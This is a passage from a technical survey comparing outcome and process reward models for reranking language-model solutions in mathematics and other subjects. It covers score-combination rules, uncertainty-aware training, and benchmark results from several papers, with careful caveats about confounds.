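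Researchers also use different rules to combine step scores when they compare PRMs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product of the scores for PRMs trained to classify steps and the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of scores, following the papers that introduced them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last step's score. Each rule can be sensible for its model, but part of the difference between two PRMs' results may then come from the rules.

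Under the last-step rule, a PRM works like an ORM at test time because the reranker uses only the final step's score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that such a PRM, trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, still did better than an ORM. The paper suggests that predicting success at every step helped the model learn better internal representations of the solutions. If so, the step labels helped during training, and the reranker could benefit without using the earlier steps' scores. Ranking by the minimum score can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found four public PRMs that gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions, so the minimum was often the final step's score.

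### Training the combined score

A PRM normally learns each step score separately, and the user chooses afterward how to combine them. If the scores are multiplied, small errors compound. For example, a PRM that gives 0.98 to steps that are correct 99.5 percent of the time assigns a 20-step solution a product of 0.67, when the true chance that every step is correct is about 0.90. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the product itself, a method called conditional reward modeling.

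Their model predicts $h_t$, the chance that the solution first goes wrong at step $t$ if it has not gone wrong before. "Wrong" here means that the solution can no longer lead to the correct answer. The score for the whole solution is

$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

For a solution with the right answer, the training loss is $-\log S_T$. For one with the wrong answer, it is $-\log(1-S_T)$ plus a term that rewards the model for locating the first wrong step, $z$:

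$$-\log\Big[h_z\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}(1-h_t)\Big].$$

Since the outcome label now trains the whole product, the model can learn to offset the effect of length. A score of 0.8 is meant to be the same estimated chance of a correct answer for short and long solutions, and across problems. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues ranked solutions to different questions together, their model put correct ones near the top more reliably than the alternatives did. Best-of-N never compares solutions to different questions, so this consistency across problems matters more for setting a common acceptance threshold.

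The gains in reranking were smaller. The method reached 56.6 percent accuracy when choosing among 32 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solutions to each MATH-500 problem, compared with 55.2 percent for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With eight solutions, the ordinary PRM did better, reaching 54.2 percent compared with 53.0 percent for the method.

An ablation tested how much the location labels contributed. Without them, accuracy was 47.0 percent with eight solutions and fell to 38.2 percent with 128. Location labels for a tenth of the relevant data raised these figures to 52.4 and 47.6 percent, and the full set raised them to 53.0 and 56.6 percent. An ordinary ORM, which trains only on outcome labels, reached 51.6 and 49.2 percent in the same experiments. Much of the drop therefore comes from training this particular product without telling the model where solutions go wrong, rather than from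 a general limit on outcome labels.

### Scores with a measure of confidence

Monte Carlo labels are also imprecise, because a few continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. Ordinary training treats the observed success rate as exact, and the resulting PRM's scores don't show how reliable they are. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to predict both a chance of success, $\mu$, and a concentration, $\kappa$, which is higher when the model is more confident. Together, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ define a Beta distribution over the possible chances of success, from 0 to 1. The training loss is low when this distribution assigns a high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations. A second term penalizes high confidence when $\mu$ is far from the observed rate.

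The uncertainty of a step score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Two steps can both score 0.90 but differ in uncertainty, which is 0.17 when $\kappa = 2$ and 0.04 when $\kappa = 50$. To rank candidates, Li and colleagues take the mean step score and subtract a penalty proportional to the share of steps whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The penalty helps when picking the top-scoring candidate, because an unusually high score is more likely to be an error if the evidence for it is weak.

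When choosing among 16 candidates on four benchmarks that combine images and text, the method was on average 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points more accurate than a standard PRM trained on the same counts, depending on the underlying model. The two PRMs were about equally good at detecting wrong steps. The methods differed in both training loss and ranking rule, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty penalty.

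Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. Their system stops if a cautious estimate for the leading candidate is higher than an optimistic estimate for every other one. Otherwise, it samples new continuations from a doubtful step in a competing solution. With at most 16 candidates, this used 17 to 34 percent fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and slightly improved accuracy.

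The PRM's confidence is still about the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether a step is correct. If the completer reliably fixes a certain mistake, nearly all its continuations from that step will reach the right answer, and the PRM can learn to give the wrong step a high score with high confidence.

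## Head-to-head reranking results on mathematics

The first direct comparisons of ORMs and PRMs used step labels from human annotators. The two performed almost equally well on grade-school problems, but the PRM was clearly better on competition problems.

### A near tie on grade-school problems

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared outcome reward models with step-level reward models on GSM8K. They sampled 96 candidate solutions for each of 1,319 test problems from a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Choosing the answer with the highest total score across candidates (weighted voting) lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

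| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The ORM removed a third of the majority vote's errors. The PRM gained a further 0.7 points, or nine problems. The two methods are also close in the last column, which Uesato and colleagues call trace error and which comes from human checks of 200 correct answers per method. If both annotators had to find a mistake, the rate is 0.6 percent for the ORM and 0.5 percent for the PRM. If one annotator was enough, the rates are 8.3 and 6.5 percent.

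This experiment measures how much a small set of step labels adds to an ORM. It does not compare step labels with outcome labels, because the PRM learned from both. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with step labels, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights and adjusted it at a very low learning rate. They also tried a cheaper source of step labels, a rule that matches the numbers in intermediate calculations. A reward model trained on those labels had an error rate of 15.9 percent, slightly worse than the ORM, so denser labels did not help when they were less accurate.

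The ORM may already have learned most of what the step labels could add. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since the first steps of a solution don't show whether a later step will be wrong. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom reaches the right answer.

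The two reward models were also about equally good at flagging doubtful answers. Skipping the 30 percent of problems where the chosen solution scored lowest cut the error rate on the rest about fivefold with either model, from 14.1 to 2.7 percent with the PRM.

### A clear win on competition problems

A year later Lightman and colleagues used a generator built on GPT-4, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, the ORM for 72.4 percent and the majority vote for 69.6 percent. The PRM led at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the number rose.

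The ORM learned from 100 random solutions to each training problem, about ten times as many solutions in total as the PRM's 75,000, which were mostly convincing wrong solutions. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. They could not train the ORM on the PRM's solutions alone because too few were correct, and mixing in random solutions did not improve it. The 5.8-point gap is therefore between the best PRM and the best ORM they could build, which differed in several ways besides their labels.

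The gap between the PRM and the ORM appeared at every level of difficulty. On the fifth of the problems that the generator solved most often, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM's held steady. Credit assignment should matter most on hard problems, so it is less likely to explain why an ORM would pick convincing wrong answers to easy ones.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the same models on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC mathematics competitions. All of these exams came out after the researchers had assembled the pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

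| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM did best on every exam, which makes it unlikely that its success on MATH came from memorised test problems. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over the vote comes entirely from the AMC. The PRM's advantage over the ORM ranged from three or four questions on the AMC to eight on AP Calculus, though each exam is too short to support much of a conclusion by itself.

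### Three sets of labels for the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data. They used much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labeled each solution in three ways. The first method checked the final answer. The other two used the large PRM in place of human annotators. One labeled each step up to the first mistake, and the other labeled the whole solution "correct" only if the PRM accepted every step.

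The reward models trained on step labels were clearly the best at choosing among 500 candidates, for every amount of training data. ORMs trained on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions did better than ORMs trained on final-answer checks, but worse than the models trained on step labels. This remaining gap is the best evidence in the literature that sparse labels themselves make a worse reranker. The verdicts and step labels came from the same judge and covered the same solutions, and differed only in whether they located the first mistake.

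The experiment, however, matched the number of solutions but not the cost of labeling them. Outcome labels in mathematics cost so little that a developer could collect far more than 200 per problem. The results also come from small 2023 models learning from a larger model. A stronger model might detect more of the mistakes without labels that mark where they are.

Lightman and colleagues consider outcome labels from the large PRM a fairer baseline than those from final-answer checks, but leave the choice to the reader. Final-answer checks are the realistic alternative for someone building a mathematics reranker, but the PRM's labels are the right comparison for studying sparsity because they remove most of the difference in label accuracy.

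### Reconciling the two results

Lightman and colleagues believe that the amount of step labeling explains why they found a large gap and Uesato and colleagues did not. In the small-scale experiment, a reranker trained on a few solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison, with 1,560 solutions labeled by step and roughly 680,000 sampled solutions, 96 per training problem, labeled by outcome. On this view, their near tie already shows that step labels are more efficient, and the step-level reranker would have led if they had labeled more solutions by step.

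The explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap could have other causes. The second study used harder problems and a stronger generator. The PRM in the first study also inherited everything the ORM had learned, so it was not trained on a few step labels alone. Later results suggest that the gap depends partly on the problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues used the same labeling method on GSM8K and MATH and found a smaller gap on GSM8K. They suggest that ORMs work well on GSM8K because its solutions have fewer steps.

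### Automatic step labels

Wang, Li and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM on the same solutions, about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The PRM's labels came from sampled continuations, and it scored each solution by its lowest step score. Three models each generated 256 candidates per problem. The table shows final-answer accuracy, averaged over three sets of samples.

| Test and generator | Majority vote | ORM, top score | PRM, top score | ORM, weighted vote | PRM, weighted vote |
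|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| GSM8K, LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500, LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| MATH-500, LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

When each system returned its top-scoring candidate, the PRM scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500. The ORM was much better than a majority vote on GSM8K but no better on MATH-500. The common claim about ORMs predicts this pattern.

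Weighted voting narrowed the gap between the PRM and the ORM in every row. On GSM8K it left the PRM ahead by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Uesato and colleagues also used weighted voting on GSM8K, which may have contributed to their near tie. Voting dilutes the effect of a single overrated candidate, and the ORM seems to have overrated more candidates than the PRM did.

The PRM also learned faster, and with 10,000 training solutions it was about 4 points more accurate than the ORM. But its labels took far more computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the data and training such a PRM takes about 39 times as much computation in total as it does for an ORM. *Math-Shepherd* does not compare the PRM with an ORM given the same computing budget, so it does not show that step labels were the best use of that computation.

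The PRM's lead disappeared when the generator improved. Before reinforcement learning, a small Mistral-7B generator scored 35.1 percent on MATH-500 with a majority vote, 36.4 with an ORM and 37.3 with a PRM. After Wang, Li and colleagues trained it with a PRM's step scores as the reward, the majority vote reached 42.3 percent, the ORM 41.3 and the PRM 41.1. They conclude that the reward models were no longer strong enough for the better generator. The generator may also have learned to write solutions that the PRM overrates, which would mainly hurt the PRM. Weighted voting still raised accuracy slightly, to 43.1 percent with the ORM and 43.5 with the PRM.

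Reward model size also affected accuracy. As candidates were added, accuracy kept rising with the 70-billion-parameter reward models but declined with the 7-billion-parameter ones. A small reward model choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than a majority vote.

### When the reward model and the generator do not match

A reward model works best on solutions like those it was trained on, and this can matter more than whether it was trained on step or outcome labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K did worse on MATH than one trained on automatic labels. Wang, Li and colleagues say this is because the solutions in PRM800K came from a GPT-4 model rather than the open models under test, and because their own dataset was four times as large.

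*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) reports one result that favors a PRM and one that favors an ORM. With solutions from a PaLM 2 model, the PRM's lead over an ORM grew with the number of candidates. They then fine-tuned the generator to revise its earlier attempts. The PRM was less effective on these revisions because it had been trained on the original generator's solutions, and an ORM trained on the revisions did better. They did not train a new PRM because generating the step labels would have taken too much compute.

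ORMs have a practical advantage because generators change often and developers can easily relabel new solutions by outcome. An ORM trained on current data can therefore outperform a PRM trained on old data, even if the PRM would do better when both are trained on the same solutions.

### Released reward models in one table

Yuan and colleagues, who claim that sparse rewards make ORMs rerank poorly, also tested six reward models that other groups had released. They used MATH-500, three generators, and 4, 16 and 64 candidates per problem. The table averages their results over the three candidate counts.

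| Reward model | Listed as | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusRM-7B | ORM | 19.5 | 51.0 | 70.3 | 46.9 |
| SkyworkRM-Llama3.1-8B | ORM | 19.7 | 49.2 | 71.7 | 46.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ORM | 20.3 | 48.6 | 70.8 | 46.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 19.1 | 51.7 | 65.9 | 45.6 |
| RLHFlow-8B, Mistral data | PRM | 24.9 | 51.5 | 71.0 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow-8B, DeepSeek data | PRM | 21.8 | 54.8 | 70.7 | 49.1 |

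Two of the PRMs have the highest overall averages, about 2 points above the ORMs, and the third PRM has the lowest. With the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B, the PRMs have no advantage. The largest lead in the table occurs when the PRM trained on Mistral's solutions ranks a Mistral model's solutions, which again suggests that matching the training data to the generator helps.

The models listed as ORMs are also a poor test of outcome labels. SkyworkRM learned from preference pairs on general topics and mathematics. ArmoRM learned from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. EurusRM comes closest to an ORM, because its training data included pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, but it also learned from general preference data. All three score a response as a whole, as an ORM does, but none was trained only on whether final answers were right, so their weaknesses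 may come from learning what people like.

All six models were also trained on different problems and solutions, as Yuan and colleagues point out. The scoring rule may have lowered the PRMs' results, because Yuan and colleagues used the lowest step score, and the last step's score usually works better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, as all three were. No ordinary ORM in the table was trained on the same data as a PRM, so we can't tell from these results whether sparse labels were the problem. Yuan and colleagues also trained reward models on their own data, including a version of Math-Shepherd that averaged 47.8 percent, but they compared it with their own method for getting step scores from outcome labels, not with a standard ORM.

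### ORMs trained on correctness at scale

*AceMath* (2024) describes ORMs that reranked well after training only on whether solutions were correct. The training set has 356,000 problems with six solutions each, or about 2.1 million solutions. Most of the solutions came from 14 language models, so they include many styles of reasoning and many kinds of mistakes. A program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, and the set includes only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. Each ORM gives a solution one score, at the last token, and is trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

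Automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format. To reduce such errors, the developers ranked the solutions with an existing reward model, then sampled from the highest-scoring correct ones and the lowest-scoring incorrect ones. This raised the 7-billion-parameter ORM's score on their benchmark only slightly, from 67.1 to 67.4 percent. A possible drawback is that the method leaves out the most convincing wrong solutions, which Lightman and colleagues deliberately included.

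The benchmark combines seven sets of problems. For each problem, eight generators produced eight solutions each, and each reward model chose among eight solutions drawn at random from the 64. The results are averages over 100 random draws.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four general-purpose reward models | 61.3–62.8% |
| Majority vote | 65.0% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 66.2% |
| AceMath ORM, 7B | 67.4% |
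| Qwen2.5-Math ORM, 72B | 68.5% |
| AceMath ORM, 72B | 69.5% |
| At least one correct (Pass@8) | 77.2% |

All three ORMs beat both the PRM and the majority vote, while the general-purpose reward models did worse than the vote. One of these general-purpose models was a later version of the SkyworkRM that Yuan and colleagues list as an ORM. About half of Skywork's training data was mathematical, so a lack of mathematics probably doesn't fully explain its weakness. Learning from correctness seems to matter, and the amount and variety of the data may matter too.

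The fairest comparison is between the two 7-billion-parameter models, and it is closer than the averages suggest. Most of the ORM's lead comes from the multiple-choice set MMLU-STEM, where it scored 80.8 percent to the PRM's 74.0. On the other six sets the two are nearly equal on average, and on MATH-500 the PRM led by 86.6 percent to 85.5. The ORM's training data included 2,000 multiple-choice problems with short solutions like those in MMLU-STEM, and at least four of the benchmark's eight generators had also supplied solutions for the ORM's training. The result shows that an ORM can match a good PRM when its developers collect enough suitable data, but given these overlaps with the benchmark, it doesn't prove that outcome labels are better.

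The order is the same on RewardMath, a harder test in which a reward model must pick the one correct solution out of ten, so a random choice succeeds 10 percent of the time. The 7-billion-parameter AceMath ORM succeeded on 57.8 percent of problems, the Skywork PRM on 51.3 percent and the Math-Shepherd PRM on 17.2 percent. Both 72-billion-parameter ORMs reached about 69 percent.

The choice of loss made little difference. The largest AceMath ORM scored 68.7 percent on the main benchmark when trained to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, 0.9 points lower than when it was trained to compare solutions. It still scored 2.4 points above the PRM, though the PRM was a tenth of the size.

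### PRMs below a majority vote

The most recent comparison is less favourable to PRMs. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, tested seven released PRMs on solutions from the AceMath benchmark, with up to 64 candidates per problem. With 64 candidates, every one of the seven did worse than a majority vote on every one of the seven sets of problems. The results on CollegeMath, a set of college-level problems, include some of the clearest declines:

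| Selection method | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Skywork PRM | 63.1% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 59.2% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 60.8% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| RLHFlow PRM, Mistral data | 59.2% | 57.3% | 53.2% |
| Outcome-trained model (OVM) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| SPRM | 69.4% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
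| At least one correct | 77.9% | 86.1% | 89.0% |

Six of the seven PRMs lost accuracy as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 64, which can happen when a scoring model's highest scores are unreliable. Several also declined on OlympiadBench, where the RLHFlow PRM fell from 12.7 to 8.0 percent. On the other problem sets, accuracy changed little for most of the PRMs and usually improved for the Skywork PRM.

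The OVM was trained on outcome labels copied to every step, much like the token-level ORM of Cobbe and colleagues. With 64 candidates per problem, it chose a correct solution for 49.8 percent of problems, averaged over all seven sets. The seven PRMs ranged from 49.3 to 58.8 percent, and majority voting reached 70.6 percent. Step labels did not guarantee a better reranker than outcome labels here, although the models also differed in size and training data.

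SPRM, the PRM that Bao and colleagues propose, derives its step labels from outcome labels. It was the only reward model in the tables to keep up with the vote. With 8 candidates it averaged 67.8 percent against 65.6 for the vote, and with 64 candidates the two were about equal, at 70.3 and 70.6 percent.

These figures need caution, because *AceMath* reports very different ones for the same PRM on the same benchmark. Both papers tested the Skywork PRM with eight candidates:

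| Problem set | *AceMath*: majority vote | *AceMath*: Skywork PRM | *SPRM*: majority vote | *SPRM*: Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | 83.1% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| CollegeMath | 45.0% | 46.3% | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.7% | 46.5% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average of all seven sets | 65.0% | 66.2% | 65.6% | 57.0% |

The PRM beats the vote on all four of these sets in one paper and loses on all four in the other. The candidates, the problems or the grading must have differed, because even Pass@8, which involves no reward model, is 56.4 percent on CollegeMath in *AceMath* and 82.7 percent in *SPRM*. How each team divided solutions into steps could also matter. *AceMath* suggests that the Skywork PRM does poorly on human-written solutions because they lack the reasoning steps it relies on.

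Some of the results in *SPRM* are also oddly stable. The PRM trained on PRM800K has exactly the same accuracy on CollegeMath with 4 candidates as with 64, despite the many new solutions in the larger pool. Ties are one possible cause, because if many candidates share the top score and the system returns the first, adding more changes nothing. For each table entry, Bao and colleagues report the best result among several scoring rules, which should make the PRMs look better. The tables have no error bars. The results are a reason to test a released PRM against a majority vote before using it, but the size of the shortfall may be specific to this setup.

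PRMs also varied widely in tests of search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) used several PRMs to guide a Llama-3.1-8B generator. Results with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs stayed below majority voting, while results with the Skywork PRM and newer ones from Qwen improved with more computation. The paper suggests that the base model may partly explain this, since a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model generalised better than those built on Mistral and Llama.

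*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, with the same test-time compute, an ORM was more accurate on average than a PRM on mathematics problems in many languages. But the ORM reranked finished solutions, while the PRM guided a search by scoring solutions as they were being written, so the study compares reranking with search as much as it compares the two kinds of reward model.

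### What final-answer accuracy leaves out

Nearly all of these comparisons count a choice as correct if its final answer is correct, so two systems can score alike and still differ in how well they reason. Uesato and colleagues trained one generator on worked solutions and another only by rewarding correct final answers. When an ORM chose among their candidates, the two had similar final-answer error rates, 14.8 and 16.6 percent. But among solutions with correct answers, 4.4 percent of the first generator's contained faulty reasoning, compared with 12.4 percent of the second's. The estimates are imprecise, but this difference is much larger than that between the ORM and the PRM on the same candidates.

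Final-answer accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a reward model can find a mistake. Bao and colleagues trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 20,000 solutions with different labels. They then scored each version from 0 to 100 on how well it found the first wrong step in a solution or recognised that there was none. The model trained on outcome labels scored 29.5, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels 34.9, and the one trained on a language model's judgments of each step 57.0. A model trained on human labels scored 47.9, though it was trained on different solutions.

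The outcome-trained model's low score is compatible with the finding that an ORM agreed with 85 percent of step labels on GSM8K. An ORM can agree with most step labels and still place the first mistake one step too early or too late, which counts as a failure in the test where the outcome-trained model scored low. Its scores also estimate the chance of a correct final answer, not whether a step is correct.

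If a program only needs the answer, the best reranker is the one that selects the most correct answers. A student who reads the solution also needs the steps to be right, to use an example from Uesato and colleagues. In their experiments, whether the steps were right depended more on how the generator was trained than on the choice of reward model. They started from a generator trained on worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning with either an ORM or a PRM, and then reranked with the reward model used in that training. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4 percent had faulty reasoning with the ORM and 3.8 percent with the PRM.

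## Reranking outside mathematics and on long reasoning

PRMs beat ORMs most clearly on competition mathematics, where people can check a solution line by line. In law or medicine, a step may be a claim that only a specialist could judge. To find out whether the PRM's advantage extends to such subjects, Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of scorer under one protocol. Two are classifiers, an ORM and a PRM, which output scores directly. The other two are generative verifiers. The generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution and ends with one verdict. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first one it marks wrong.

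### Four scorers, fourteen subjects

In mathematics, the results matched earlier work. The scorers were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, and the smaller of two ORM classifiers did worse than a majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat both classifiers, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. The ORMs' training labels came from the human step labels, with a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. False positives in the labels therefore can't explain why the ORM classifier did worse than the PRM classifier, so this result is some of the better evidence that sparse labels hurt reranking.

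For other subjects, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice question set with up to ten options per question and 14 categories, including law, health, history and engineering. The training data contained about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. The outcome labels came from the answer key, and the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the step labels. The table shows accuracy on 2,063 test questions when each scorer chose among 16 candidate solutions. The PRM classifier ranked candidates by their lowest step score.

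| Generator | Majority vote | ORM classifier | PRM classifier | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
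| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The two classifiers perform about equally well, and both beat the majority vote easily except on solutions from the strongest generator. Poor tuning does not explain the tie. When Lee and colleagues varied the PRM classifier's training settings, the best version reached 66.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, compared with 65.4 percent for the ORM classifier in the same test. The overall pattern also held when they built the scorers on two other base models.

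The generative ORM did best with every generator, though it took more than 100 times as long as a classifier to score each solution. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair when there are few candidates. With four candidates it averaged 60.9 percent, compared with 62.5 for the ORM classifier and 62.1 for the PRM classifier. With 16 candidates it matched both classifiers but remained well below the generative ORM.

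One experiment does suggest a disadvantage of sparse labels. When Lee and colleagues trained each scorer on a single subject instead of all 14, both classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, and the ORM classifier lost slightly more. They attribute the difference to its sparser labels. When trained on all 14 subjects, the ORM classifier did not trail the other classifier.

The test itself may favour ORMs, because multiple-choice questions produce more lucky answers, and a PRM loses accuracy by rejecting them.

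### Do errors add up over long solutions?

Lee and colleagues offer several explanations for the PRMs' weaker results, starting with length. A PRM judges every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose that it flags 2 percent of correct steps as mistakes and that these false alarms are independent. A correct solution of $T$ steps then triggers at least one false alarm with probability

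$$1 - 0.98^T,$$

which is 18 percent for ten steps and 64 percent for fifty. A system that rejects any solution with a flagged step would throw out most correct fifty-step solutions. If false alarms tend to come in clusters, for example because the PRM does not understand a solution's notation, the same alarm rate rejects fewer correct solutions.

Reranking is less sensitive to this problem because the PRM also raises false alarms on the correct steps in wrong solutions. Suppose a wrong solution contains one wrong step, which the PRM misses 40 percent of the time. The solution passes if the PRM misses that step and raises no false alarm on the others.

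| Steps | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 33% | 2.45 |
| 50 | 36% | 15% | 2.45 |

The ratio in the last column determines how accurate selection can become with many samples, and it is the same for both lengths. If all candidates are equally long, false alarms only increase the number of candidates the system needs. They do more harm when lengths differ, because a wrong ten-step solution passes 33 percent of the time, nearly as often as a correct fifty-step solution.

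Lee and colleagues prove a related result for PRMs that multiply their step scores. The errors in the logarithms of the scores add up, and the expected squared error of the total is at least

$$(\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

$\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step, $k$ is the largest distance between two steps whose errors can be related, and $\rho$ limits how much nearby errors can cancel out. The typical error therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the length. If each step score is typically off by 5 percent and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 17 percent after ten steps and 42 percent after fifty.

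The corresponding bound for ORMs does not depend on length, but only because the proof assumes the same upper limit on the variance of an ORM's error at every length. Long solutions may well be harder for an ORM to judge too. In addition, the theorem covers products of step scores, while the PRM classifier in the experiments used the minimum step score.

The experiments support the idea more strongly for accepting and rejecting solutions than for ranking them. As solutions grew longer, both PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. For reranking, Lee and colleagues correlated each scorer's gain over a majority vote with the average number of steps in each subject. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the PRM classifier, 0.32 for the ORM classifier and 0.40 for the generative ORM. Only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically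 significant by the usual standard, which with 14 subjects requires a correlation stronger than about 0.53.

Using only the last step's score lowered the PRM classifier's average accuracy with 16 candidates from 65.4 to 64.5 percent, which suggests that combining many scores is not its main problem. But the test is flawed because the PRM trained only on steps up to the first mistake, so it never learned to score the steps after one.

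### Solutions that correct themselves

A PRM that treats everything after a mistake as wrong will reject a solution even if it later corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right final answer, and found that PRMs were especially bad at recognising that these answers were right. Larger ORMs did better on such solutions than smaller ones, but larger PRMs did worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger PRMs may have learned more thoroughly to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong.

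This weakness can't by itself explain why the PRM classifier lost its lead outside mathematics. ProcessBench consists of mathematics problems, and the PRM classifier was still the better reranker on mathematics. To explain the lost lead, self-correction would have to be more common, or matter more, in the other subjects. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often it occurs in MMLU-Pro, because the result would depend on how reliable the language model's step labels were.

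Self-correction may also be rarer than long solutions suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and finds that when a model re-examines its work after reaching an answer, it rarely changes that answer. Training on solutions with many of these re-examinations improves accuracy, but mainly by making the first answer more likely to be right. These findings cover only what a model does after its first answer. It may still correct mistakes before reaching it, and a strict PRM would penalise those solutions too.

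Monte Carlo labels credit a wrong step when a continuation corrects it and reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this as an error in the labels. Its method uses a language model to find continuations that explicitly revise the step, and stops counting them as successes. This should help a process reward model find mistakes, but it may not help the model choose correct answers.

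### Noisy step labels

Outside mathematics, step labels are harder to get right. The language model that labeled the MMLU-Pro solutions was instructed to find the first "bad" step. A step counted as bad if it was false, hard to verify or irrelevant, or if it led to a dead end. A correct legal argument with one poorly explained step could therefore be labeled negative from that step on. This problem didn't affect the outcome labels, which required only a comparison with the answer key.

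To test how much label noise matters, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The PRM classifier became much worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative PRM was affected less. The experiment shows that noise can seriously harm a PRM's judgments, but it doesn't show that this happened in MMLU-Pro.

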